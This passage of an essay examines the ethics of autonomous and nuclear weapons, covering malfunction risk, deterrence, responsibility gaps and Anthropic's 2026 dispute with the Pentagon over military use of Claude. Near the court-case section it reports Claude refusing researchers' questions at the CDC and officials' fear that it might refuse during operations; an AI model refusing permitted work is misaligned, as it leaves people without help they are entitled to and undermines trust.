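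It also matters who sets the tolerance. Simpson and Müller give this job to governments, with international organisations watching over badly run states. Unlike a drug regulator, whose own citizens can complain, sue or vote, a defence ministry would be deciding how much risk to impose on foreigners, possibly during a war against their country. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. A tolerance that makes sense for a navy's experts on the open sea may not make sense for a militia using the same software in a city.

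The comparison with human soldiers also assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government attacks only because it can send machines, the civilians would otherwise have been at peace, so the weapons have made them less safe however accurate they are. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and say that their conditions for using the weapons are necessary but not sufficient.

Even in a war that would have happened anyway, some people may end up worse off. Cheap drones might lead an army to patrol a remote valley where it would never have sent soldiers. The people there would then be in more danger even if the country's total deaths fell, much like the million people in Lenman's example.

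Simpson and Müller's argument is a good reply to the claim that a single possible malfunction makes an autonomous weapon wrong. It does not show that armies may use the weapons they have now, because nobody has published the error rates needed to check the first condition. Their framework also allows a much stricter verdict. They accept that some tolerances should be absolute, meaning that no failure is acceptable, usually because a failure would be too serious. They also accept that no engineer can make failure impossible. In such cases, they write, the possible harm may outweigh any value in the project. They don't apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons, but it fits them better than it fits a small drone.

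### When nobody knows the probability

So far the two imaginary weapons have had known failure rates. Suppose instead that engineers put the launch system's yearly chance of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The average of the two figures, weighted by likelihood, is about 11 in a million. The expected toll rises from 100 deaths a year to about 1,100 because of the small chance that the engineers are wrong. Hansson makes the same point about experts in general, arguing that for everyone else, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the risk.

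Such doubts matter much less for the sentry gun. Even if it malfunctioned every year, it would kill five people a year, a twentieth of the launch system's expected toll on the most optimistic estimate. Running 1,000 guns for three years would also be enough to test the one-in-a-thousand figure, but nobody can run a comparable trial for an accidental nuclear war.

This calculation still requires someone to estimate the chance that the engineers are wrong. When nobody can, a common suggestion is to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome, especially if the damage could never be undone. Hansson gives the example of someone who has carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If another person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, it is still reasonable for him to refuse.

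The refusal is easy because he has nothing to gain by agreeing. With nuclear weapons, every option has a terrible worst case. A country that keeps them may start a war by accident, and one that gives them up may be conquered or destroyed by an enemy that kept its own. Treating the worst case as infinitely bad makes the choice harder, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, has an infinite expected loss. Two policies that both carry that risk then come out equally bad, even if one is a thousand times safer.

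### Goodin's case for disarmament

In 1985 the political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to avoid this problem. In an article he later reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, he described nuclear deterrence as a way of "making nuclear war less probable by making it more probable", since a threat deters nobody unless there is a real risk that someone will carry it out.

Goodin objected that nobody knew the odds of this gamble. A few decades without nuclear war were too short a record to measure a risk that might be small but still unacceptable. Theories about how wars start contradicted one another, and psychologists had found that people are poor at judging probabilities and overconfident in their estimates. Experts disagreed about whether a new weapon such as the cruise missile made war more or less likely. Goodin thought a sensible person would not bet the family home on unknown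 odds, and that it was reckless to bet millions of lives on them.

He proposed sorting outcomes into the impossible, the possible and the certain, and trying above all to make a catastrophe impossible. He defended this approach for cases where the potential loss is so close to infinite that any chance of it is too much, and for cases where people have a good idea of what their actions make possible or impossible but can't reliably estimate the probabilities. He believed nuclear weapons policy fit both descriptions.

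Universal nuclear disarmament would make nuclear war impossible. More controversially, Goodin argued that one superpower alone could make all-out nuclear war impossible by giving up its nuclear weapons and keeping only defensive conventional forces. He reasoned that the other superpower would have no reason to destroy a country that could not threaten it, and that a conqueror would want to preserve what it conquered.

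This conclusion assumed that there were only two nuclear superpowers, and that the one that kept its weapons would be minimally rational and not bent on genocide. Goodin accepted that it might still set off a few warheads, for instance to back up blackmail. The conclusion also assumed that preventing all-out nuclear war mattered at least as much as everything disarmament might sacrifice, such as freedom from tyranny. The assumption of two superpowers looks much weaker now than it did in 1985, because nine states have nuclear weapons and China's arsenal is growing fast. Goodin thought that if there were several superpowers, all of them should disarm, or at least all but one.

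His proposal would have reduced the danger from false alarms. If one side had no nuclear missiles, the other would know that a computer warning of hundreds of incoming missiles was wrong. But the remaining arsenal could still malfunction, and a single accidental explosion could kill a huge number of people. Eliminating that risk would require every country to disarm.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "impossible". Goodin counts an outcome as impossible when no credible scenario leads to it, and he admits in a footnote that credibility comes in degrees, which one could convert into ordinary probabilities. So he still has to judge that the chance of an attack on a disarmed country is practically zero. Defenders of deterrence make a very similar judgement when they say that no rational leader would attack a country that can strike back.

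The philosopher Jan Narveson argued at a conference that truly rational leaders on both sides would never let deterrence break down. Goodin replied that leaders who believe they are about to be destroyed often behave irrationally, and that leaving a harmless country alone takes very little rationality. His reply is plausible, but it is a claim about what is more likely.

### Replies from defenders of deterrence

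Another critic of Goodin, the historian Marc Trachtenberg, said that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every atomic bomb it had on the Soviet Union, even though it saw itself as a humane country and had far more of these weapons than its enemy. Goodin answered that American planners had intended this only as a response to an overwhelming Soviet invasion of Western Europe. A country with purely defensive forces could not launch such an invasion.

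The strategist Colin Gray argued that governments are bad at predicting when a mad leader will take power in a rival country, and that rebuilding a country's defences might take ten years or more. Goodin expected enough warning, because no leader could start a holocaust on the first day in office. Gray has the better case, because a leader who inherits a nuclear arsenal can use it long before a disarmed country can build one.

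Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, objected that Goodin's logic would require people to remove every potentially lethal object from their homes. Goodin replied that he would happily get rid of handguns but keep the kitchen knives, because long experience shows that people rarely murder one another with knives, and there is no such experience with nuclear weapons. This reply limits his argument, because if experience can settle the matter for kitchen knives, it can also do so for small autonomous weapons once armies have used them enough and kept honest records.

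In 1983, the Harvard Nuclear Study Group called hopes of escaping nuclear weapons a dead end. It recommended making nuclear war less likely while accepting that nobody could rule it out. Its members included Joseph Nye and Scott Sagan, who later wrote about accidents in American nuclear forces. Nye defended a similar view in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an essay published in the Oman Observer. He recalled that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". Nye asked whether the United States could still deter Russian aggression in Europe if it destroyed its nuclear weapons, and concluded that people can live moral lives with some probability of nuclear war.

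Nye also argued, in the version The Strategist published as *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, that the record since 1945 makes the highest estimates of the yearly risk unlikely. That is true, but like the record on accidental explosions, this record can't exclude a constant yearly risk of 3%, which would make a nuclear war within the next 50 years about 78% likely.

Supporters of disarmament can argue from probabilities, even though Goodin rejected them. McMahan (1986) describes how someone who would rather live under Soviet rule than die in a nuclear war might accept a higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a lower chance of war. For instance, someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination should accept raising the risk of domination by up to five percentage points to cut the risk of war from 1% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should accept raising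 it by at most half a point. The disagreement is then partly about values, so evidence about malfunctions alone would not settle it.

Deterrence also poses a moral puzzle, because a government may threaten to retaliate even though it believes that killing millions of people in revenge would be wrong. Gregory Kavka observes in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that the intention to retaliate looks evil but may prevent an attack without harming anyone. That counts considerably in its favour, provided the weapons never go off by accident. A malfunction could kill people even if the threat had deterred an attack and nobody had decided to carry it out.

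### Pope Francis on possession

At a Vatican symposium on nuclear disarmament on 10 November 2017, Pope Francis mentioned the catastrophic humanitarian and environmental effects of any use of nuclear weapons. He then said that if one also considers the risk of "an accidental detonation as a result of error of any kind", people must firmly condemn both the threat to use these weapons and "their very possession". The Vatican published the speech as *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, and Abolition 2000's *Pope Francis denounces nuclear weapons possession* quotes these remarks.

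The Catholic Church had accepted nuclear deterrence as a temporary measure, under certain conditions. Davenport (2017) reports in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* that Pope Francis then firmly condemned possessing nuclear weapons for the first time.

His reasoning is close to the malfunction argument as it applies to nuclear weapons. He pointed to a possible error and the enormous harm it could cause, without estimating how likely the error is. But accidents were only one of his reasons. Someone could agree with him because of what the weapons would do if a government used them deliberately, and wouldn't need to change their mind if engineers made accidents impossible. A defender of deterrence could accept everything he said about accidents and reply that disarmament might lead to a worse war.

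### Whether autonomy adds anything

Nearly all of this debate was about nuclear weapons under human control. People can still build a faulty warhead, misread a warning or drop a bomb by mistake. If a small chance of mass death makes a weapon wrong, it does so whether or not a computer decides when to fire.

Autonomy can still change the chance of mass death. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every 100 years on average, and the officers who check it would wrongly respond with a nuclear attack one time in a thousand. The yearly chance of accidental war is then one in 100,000. If a computer launched the missiles whenever the alarm sounded, the chance would be one in 100. If such a war killed a hundred million people, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 a year to a million. The false alarms of the Cold War are a good reason to think human checks reduce the risk, although nobody knows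 by how much.

With smaller weapons, the effect could be good or bad. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with existing ones. The American AMRAAM missile guides itself to aircraft that the pilot often can't see, and few people think it raises a special moral problem. Horowitz considers an autonomous munition similar, as long as the person who decides to launch it knows enough about what it will do.

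He is more worried about a drone that patrols for insurgents and must repeatedly distinguish them from civilians, because it has far more chances to make mistakes its users did not predict. He is most worried about software that would plan whole military operations, though no such system seemed to exist when he wrote. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also calls it foolhardy to deploy weapons that can change their own programming.

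Wallach expects commanders to accept the risks of less powerful autonomous weapons, partly because people are often unreliable too. This comparison is fair for a single sentry gun. If the gun makes fewer fatal mistakes than the guards it replaces, that is a reason to make it autonomous. The comparison is less reassuring for 10,000 guns that share a software flaw, because they could all fail at once. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons removes only part of the risk. In the example above, the arsenal with careful officers still has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year.

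## Whether the wrong is inherent, and who would commit it

Acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*) are wrong even when everything goes to plan. So anyone who calls a weapon inherently wrong because it may malfunction has to explain why that risk makes it wrong even when it works as intended.

### Wallach's two objections

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach rejects the most destructive autonomous weapons outright because they are unpredictable. For the rest, he wants tests to measure how much risk each type poses and whether that risk is acceptable. Nobody would propose such a test for torture, so he objects to the weapons as dangerous rather than as evil in themselves.

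Wallach's (2013) claim that they are *mala in se* has a different basis. In *Terminating the Terminator*, he compared machines that pick targets and start attacks with rape and the use of biological weapons. He wrote that machines lack empathy, cannot tell soldiers from civilians, cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gains, and cannot be held responsible for their actions. These objections don't depend on malfunction, because a robot that always hit the right target would still lack empathy and could not be held responsible for the deaths.

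In 2013 Wallach applied the label to non-lethal force as well. By 2017 he applied it only to offensive weapons and accepted several exceptions. One was for missile defences, which fit his principle because they target objects with nobody aboard. Another was probably for autonomous weapons that protect refugees. This second exception is harder to explain, because a robot guarding a refugee camp would kill human attackers with no more empathy than a robot sent to attack a village. If the guard robot is acceptable, a lack of empathy can't be enough to make a machine's killing evil.

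Some of the faults he lists might also be temporary, since better software might learn to tell soldiers from civilians. Wallach replied in 2013 that such machines might never exist and that war was no place to experiment with them. Better software would not solve the problem of responsibility, because a more accurate machine is no easier to blame. That problem is therefore the most promising basis for calling these weapons inherently unethical.

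### Whether malfunction alone could be enough

Wallach's moral objection to autonomous weapons is independent of the malfunction argument. If a weapon never malfunctioned, his objection would still apply, but the malfunction argument would not. His objection would not apply to a machine that had human judgment and empathy and could answer for its actions, but that machine could still malfunction, just as a conscientious soldier can have a stroke while driving a tank. So no failure rate, however high, can show that autonomous weapons are evil for Wallach's reasons.

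A defender of the malfunction argument could appeal to recklessness instead. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger on a stranger for fun has done something terrible even if the gun only clicks. Taking the risk is itself wrong, and building an unreliable weapon could be wrong in the same way even if it never hurt anyone.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks building a weapon can be wrong only if an accident follows. But whether a risk is reckless depends on its size, the reason for taking it and the alternatives. A surgeon may rightly perform an operation that kills one patient in six, the same odds as the revolver, if the patients consent and would otherwise die. Whether building a weapon is reckless could likewise change if engineers improved it or the need for it grew. Recklessness can therefore make it wrong to build a particular weapon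 now without making it inherently wrong to build weapons of that kind.

Biological weapons come closest to combining the two ideas. Whoever releases a contagious virus can't aim it or call it back, so losing control is part of how the weapon normally works. An autonomous weapon would be comparable if its users could not predict even roughly whom it would attack. That might be true of a drone sent to hunt people across a city for a week, but not of a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. A large nuclear bomb dropped on a city kills civilians when it works perfectly, so its intended use is a better reason to call it evil in itself than the possibility of an accident.

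### Fleischman on ethical software

In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman argues that the limits of software give us a duty not to build such weapons. He grants that robots have advantages over soldiers, since they don't need sleep or fly into a rage when a comrade dies. A robot entering a room can also wait to be shot at before it fires, while a soldier has milliseconds to decide who is dangerous.

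Fleischman says military policy requires a person to authorise each attack. He doubts that this will last, because one operator can't follow many robots at once, an enemy can cut the radio link, and a robot that waits for permission may lose the fight. Without human authorisation, something else would have to restrain the robot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin received government funding to develop an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement.

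Fleischman thinks this goal is impossible. He relies on a paper by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who follow the logician A. N. Prior in arguing that a formal system for moral reasoning would need a complete description of the relevant moral rules and of the situation. Fleischman argues that combat changes too quickly for anyone to provide such a description. He compares the project to the Strategic Defense Initiative and concludes that conscientious computer scientists should condemn it.

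Fleischman's conclusion is too sweeping. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm thought that programmers might still formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Soldiers don't have a complete description of the battlefield either. A governor could also be useful without settling every moral question, for instance by blocking attacks near listed hospitals. But nobody has specified what makes a person a lawful target, so his argument is much stronger against a robot that searches for fighters in a town than against one that hunts submarines.

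The argument would no longer apply if someone built a reliable governor, so it does not show that the wrong is inherent. Some of Fleischman's other objections would still hold, such as his fear that governments will start wars more readily when their own soldiers are safe. To show why human deliberation matters, he also cites Kennedy and Khrushchev, who stepped back from war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 despite strong political and military pressure. They were deciding whether to risk a nuclear war, so the example supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons but is less relevant to a small drone choosing between two trucks.

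### Pfaff's reply

Pfaff (2020), a military ethicist at the US Army War College, gives the most direct answer. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, he takes *mala in se* to mean that using a weapon would be wrong in any context. He writes that if autonomous weapons met this definition, the American government should be working for an international ban, but he thinks nobody has shown that they do.

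Pfaff points out that conventional weapons also malfunction and kill the wrong people. Hardly anyone except pacifists considers this a reason not to buy them, as long as they are generally reliable and people can in principle trace each failure to whoever designed, made or used the weapon. If malfunction were enough to make a weapon evil in itself, rifles and artillery shells would be evil too.

He accepts that artificial intelligence makes failures harder to trace. In Iraq, some American units used software that recommended the safest routes for convoys, based on records of past attacks. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. The road had been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it, and the records therefore showed no recent attacks on convoys there. No part had broken, and the software had processed its data as designed.

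Pfaff recommends that designers and buyers keep the laws of war in mind, that operators understand how a machine will interpret their orders, and that someone be able to authorise or stop its attacks. If nobody could intervene, armies should use the machine only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as soldiers. He admits that there will still be some mistakes for which nobody is accountable. But he argues that states must defend their citizens and give their soldiers every advantage at the least possible risk, so a ban that put soldiers in more danger would be a moral failure too.

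That last argument can't settle whether the weapons are inherently evil. Nerve gas might also save the lives of some soldiers who use it, but most people don't think this would excuse using it. The duty to protect soldiers matters only if there are other grounds for thinking that a weapon is not inherently evil. Pfaff's comparison with conventional weapons provides such grounds on the question of malfunction, but it does not address Wallach's point about responsibility.

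### Who answers for a malfunction

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He then considers who could be to blame:

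- **The programmers** could not be if they had warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. They also could not be if it had learned so much from experience that they could no longer predict or control its choices.
- **The commanding officer** sent the aircraft on its mission, but if it really chose its own target, blaming the officer would be unfair.
- **The machine** could be to blame only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks this would require it to suffer in a way that people took seriously, which no foreseeable weapon could do.

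He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow specifies that the bombing was "not a mistake". The AI knew that the soldiers had surrendered and had its own reasons for killing them, so his argument is not about malfunction. He thinks a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be comparable to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they kill someone. By this reasoning, people are responsible for most malfunctions of today's weapons. The gap in responsibility appears only when machines make their own decisions in a much stronger sense than today's weapons do.

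In a 2016 article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. His main objection was now that killing people by machine fails to respect their humanity. The strongest version of that objection treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, he argued, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He concluded that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban. This objection does not depend on malfunction either, since it applies even when a robot kills the enemy soldier its users meant to kill.

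Sparrow's comparison with artillery suggests how to assign responsibility for a malfunction. Suppose a navy approves an armed drone boat knowing that it attacks the wrong target about once in 1,000 missions, and the drone sinks a fishing boat. The officials who approved the drone and the commander who sent it knowingly accepted the risk of sinking a fishing boat, though they did not choose that one. If they ignored bad test results, they are to blame. If the risk was reasonable and everyone was careful, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but the navy still owes the families an explanation and compensation. The same is true when a carefully planned air strike goes wrong.

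This reply works less well when nobody knew about the risk. Suppose a contractor's update contains a flaw that no reasonable test would have found, and a thousand drones attack the wrong vehicles. The programmers, testers, officials and commanders each knew only part of the system. Pfaff fears that armies would then learn to blame machines even when a person was at fault. He also discusses the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, who argues that using child soldiers is a crime partly because it brings people who cannot be responsible onto the battlefield. Liu would ban autonomous weapons for the same reason, however well they performed.

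A government could require a named official to accept responsibility in advance for every failure, including unforeseen ones. That would make clear who had to answer, but it might also mean punishing someone for an event they could neither foresee nor prevent, which is the unfairness Sparrow objected to. After an accidental nuclear war, by contrast, it might be clear which leaders had accepted the risk, but they might be dead, and there might be no court left to try them.

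### Forge and Parnas on the people who build weapons

Soldiers and politicians decide how to use a weapon, but researchers design it first. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge argues that weapons research is itself wrong. He reasons roughly that weapons are means of harming people, so designing them needs a justification, and the only plausible one is that they will prevent greater harm. But a design can outlast the war it was meant for, and the designer can't control who will use it later or why. Forge also denies that any weapon is inherently defensive. A missile shield, for example, might encourage its owner to attack first.

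The atomic bomb fits this argument well. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having one, but most of his colleagues stayed. The United States dropped its bombs on Japan after Germany had surrendered, and other countries later built their own.

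Forge's argument is less convincing for weapons that counter an existing threat. Someone who designs a better interceptor for Ukraine can't know who will use it in 30 years, but can be fairly sure that Russian drones will attack Ukrainian cities this month. The possibility of harm decades from now does not always outweigh the need to prevent likely harm today. Forge's argument would also apply equally to weapons that never malfunctioned, so it supports step 4 of the malfunction argument without relying on steps 1 and 2.

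Parnas drew a more limited conclusion about builders in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, a 1987 essay explaining why he resigned from the missile-defence panel. He had joined because he thought it dangerous and immoral to rely on nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and hoped to help make them obsolete. Once he decided that nobody could have good reason to trust the software, he thought it would be close to fraud to keep taking the money. Some colleagues shared his doubts but stayed, arguing that the funds would still pay for useful research.

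Parnas wrote that professionals are responsible for their own actions and can't leave moral decisions to an employer or a government. He said they must ask whether their work benefits society and whether it solves the real problem or merely satisfies a superior. He accepted military work in general, so his rule allows people to build weapons, but it forbids them to take money for a weapon they believe can't do its job, or to hide how often it fails.

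Evidence about malfunctions directly supports this rule. An engineer who knows that a drone often mistakes buses for troop carriers must tell the buyer, whether or not weapons are wrong in themselves. If the buyer plans to use the drone in a city anyway, the engineer has good reason to refuse to work on it. But an engineer who honestly reports the failure rate of a weapon that is reliable enough for its task does not break Parnas's rule.

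### A duty to build

Some philosophers and engineers argue that refusing to build such weapons may be the greater wrong. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to risk their lives without a good reason. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier, for example, nobody should send the soldier. He concluded that armies fighting for a just cause have a duty to use remotely piloted drones when these work as well as crewed aircraft, but he did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons.

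Arkin makes a case for autonomous weapons, arguing that robots could eventually have more information than soldiers and would not act from fear, anger or a desire for revenge. Fleischman quotes him as saying of his research, "We want to do better than people, to ultimately save more lives." Because his case depends on robots actually doing better, Arkin has favoured a moratorium until they can, rather than a permanent ban.

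The philosopher Erich Riesen also argues that robots could spare enemy lives. A soldier may have to kill in self-defence, but an army can accept the loss of a robot. Robots could therefore take more risks and disable people without killing them, which Riesen thinks gives states a reason to develop the technology. Disabling people instead of killing them would be a great improvement, but an army that had built reliable robots might still give them lethal weapons, which could be cheaper and more effective.

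All three arguments depend on how well the machines work, so evidence about malfunctions matters to them as much as to the case against building the weapons. If autonomous drones killed more civilians by mistake than human soldiers do, using drones to protect one's own soldiers would shift the danger onto civilians.

Missile defence is the clearest case for a duty to build. Pfaff notes that when a missile is seconds away from a ship, any delay can be fatal. An automatic interceptor might hit an airliner by mistake. Even if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, as some people think, that difference would hardly justify letting a crew of 200 die to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident. The same reasoning doesn't support a drone that hunts infantry, which doesn't stop incoming missiles.

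Another common argument is that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway. Pfaff thinks China's ambition to lead the world in AI leaves the Pentagon little choice. In 2007 Sparrow predicted that once one country could use such weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

If the weapons were evil in themselves, a rival's decision to build them would not excuse building them too. Wallach observes that the use of chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria did not lead other states to adopt them. If the wrong depends on circumstances, a rival's decision matters, but mainly when building a weapon would reduce the harm the rival's weapons could do. An autonomous interceptor that shoots down enemy drones would clearly reduce that harm. Copying the enemy's attack drone might deter some attacks, but it might also speed up an arms race and leave both sides with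 more weapons that can malfunction.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

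Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave different kinds of reasons for the two restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". But he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the weapons would also need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

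Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was therefore a judgment about current technology, since someone who thought the weapons evil in themselves would not offer to help perfect them. In its statement, Anthropic did not give a failure rate or specify how reliable a system would have to be before it agreed, so outsiders could not check the judgment or tell when it should change.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier making this decision. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports the Pentagon's view that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never have "any veto power" over it. Government lawyers later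 argued that the restrictions could create uncertainty about how the armed forces could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), citing the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

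A serious argument for this position is that elected leaders and military commanders, unlike companies, have to answer for how a country fights. If each supplier set its own limits, officers might have to check a contract before using a tool in an emergency. Officials may also know about threats and safeguards that a supplier does not.

Still, whether Claude was reliable enough is a separate question from who should decide how the armed forces use it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. An engineer may likewise refuse to certify a bridge for tanks, and the army may hire another engineer. Parnas's rule supports Anthropic's right to refuse work that it believes its product can't do safely, but doesn't give it a say over weapons that use other companies' products.

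### The court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

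On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that this law did not require the Pentagon to show bad intent. The court found it reasonable to worry that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. According to Judge Lin's order, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

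Both sides thus based their arguments on Claude's unreliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it should not, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to act when it should. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". Their remarks would apply to other companies' models too. An army that can't rely on a model to follow orders has reason to avoid both depending on it and letting it select targets without supervision.

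The dispute continues. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance.

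Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Described this way, the restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. Michael's underlying complaint was that weapons developers that supply the Pentagon can't depend on a product they aren't allowed to use for their work.

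Anthropic's refusal may have had little effect on what the armed forces can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company by September. This seems to support the claim that someone else will always build what one company refuses to build. But Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If several leading suppliers keep this restriction, the Pentagon will find it harder to replace them all.

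## What the public, the law and governments accept

### Opinion polls

Most Americans share Anthropic's view that a person should control lethal force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which 79% said a human should always make the final decision. In March, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, asked 2,200 people whether an AI-powered system should need a human operator's approval to kill a target. Some 73% said yes and 13% said no.

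In the February poll, 75% also agreed that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Amodei gave much the same reason. The poll result is hard to interpret because people could agree with the statement whether they would accept the weapons once they improved or never accept them.

Public opinion on autonomous weapons varies between countries. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 22% supported it. In the United States 52% were against and 24% in favour, while Israelis were evenly split and half of Indians were in favour.

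Two years later Ipsos asked the same question in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 62% were against. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 66% of these opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might suffer technical failures. About 26% of everyone surveyed, then, were opponents who worried about technical failure.

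Opposition was weaker in a survey that asked a milder question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, who rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). The question described a defensive weapon that hits enemy units, so it gave people little reason to think about mistakes.

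People who rejected machine killing on principle rated this system lower, but respondents' opinions of AI's benefits to society predicted the rating about four times as strongly as this objection did. People who saw AI as more dangerous were, unexpectedly, somewhat more favourable to the system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think it is too risky for their own country to go without such a powerful technology, though the survey could not test this.

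Competition also changes opinions. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% favoured it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them. In an experiment with 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that news of rivals or allies developing autonomous weapons raised support. Competition did not reduce support for international limits, however, so some people apparently want their country to keep up until everyone agrees to stop.

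### Errors or machine killing?

An experiment can show more easily than a poll whether people would still object to an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier, because it can give randomly chosen groups different information about the weapon.

In an early experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told some Americans that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and told others that they would work no better (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*). Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Without any such information, 48% of people opposed the weapons and 38% favoured them.

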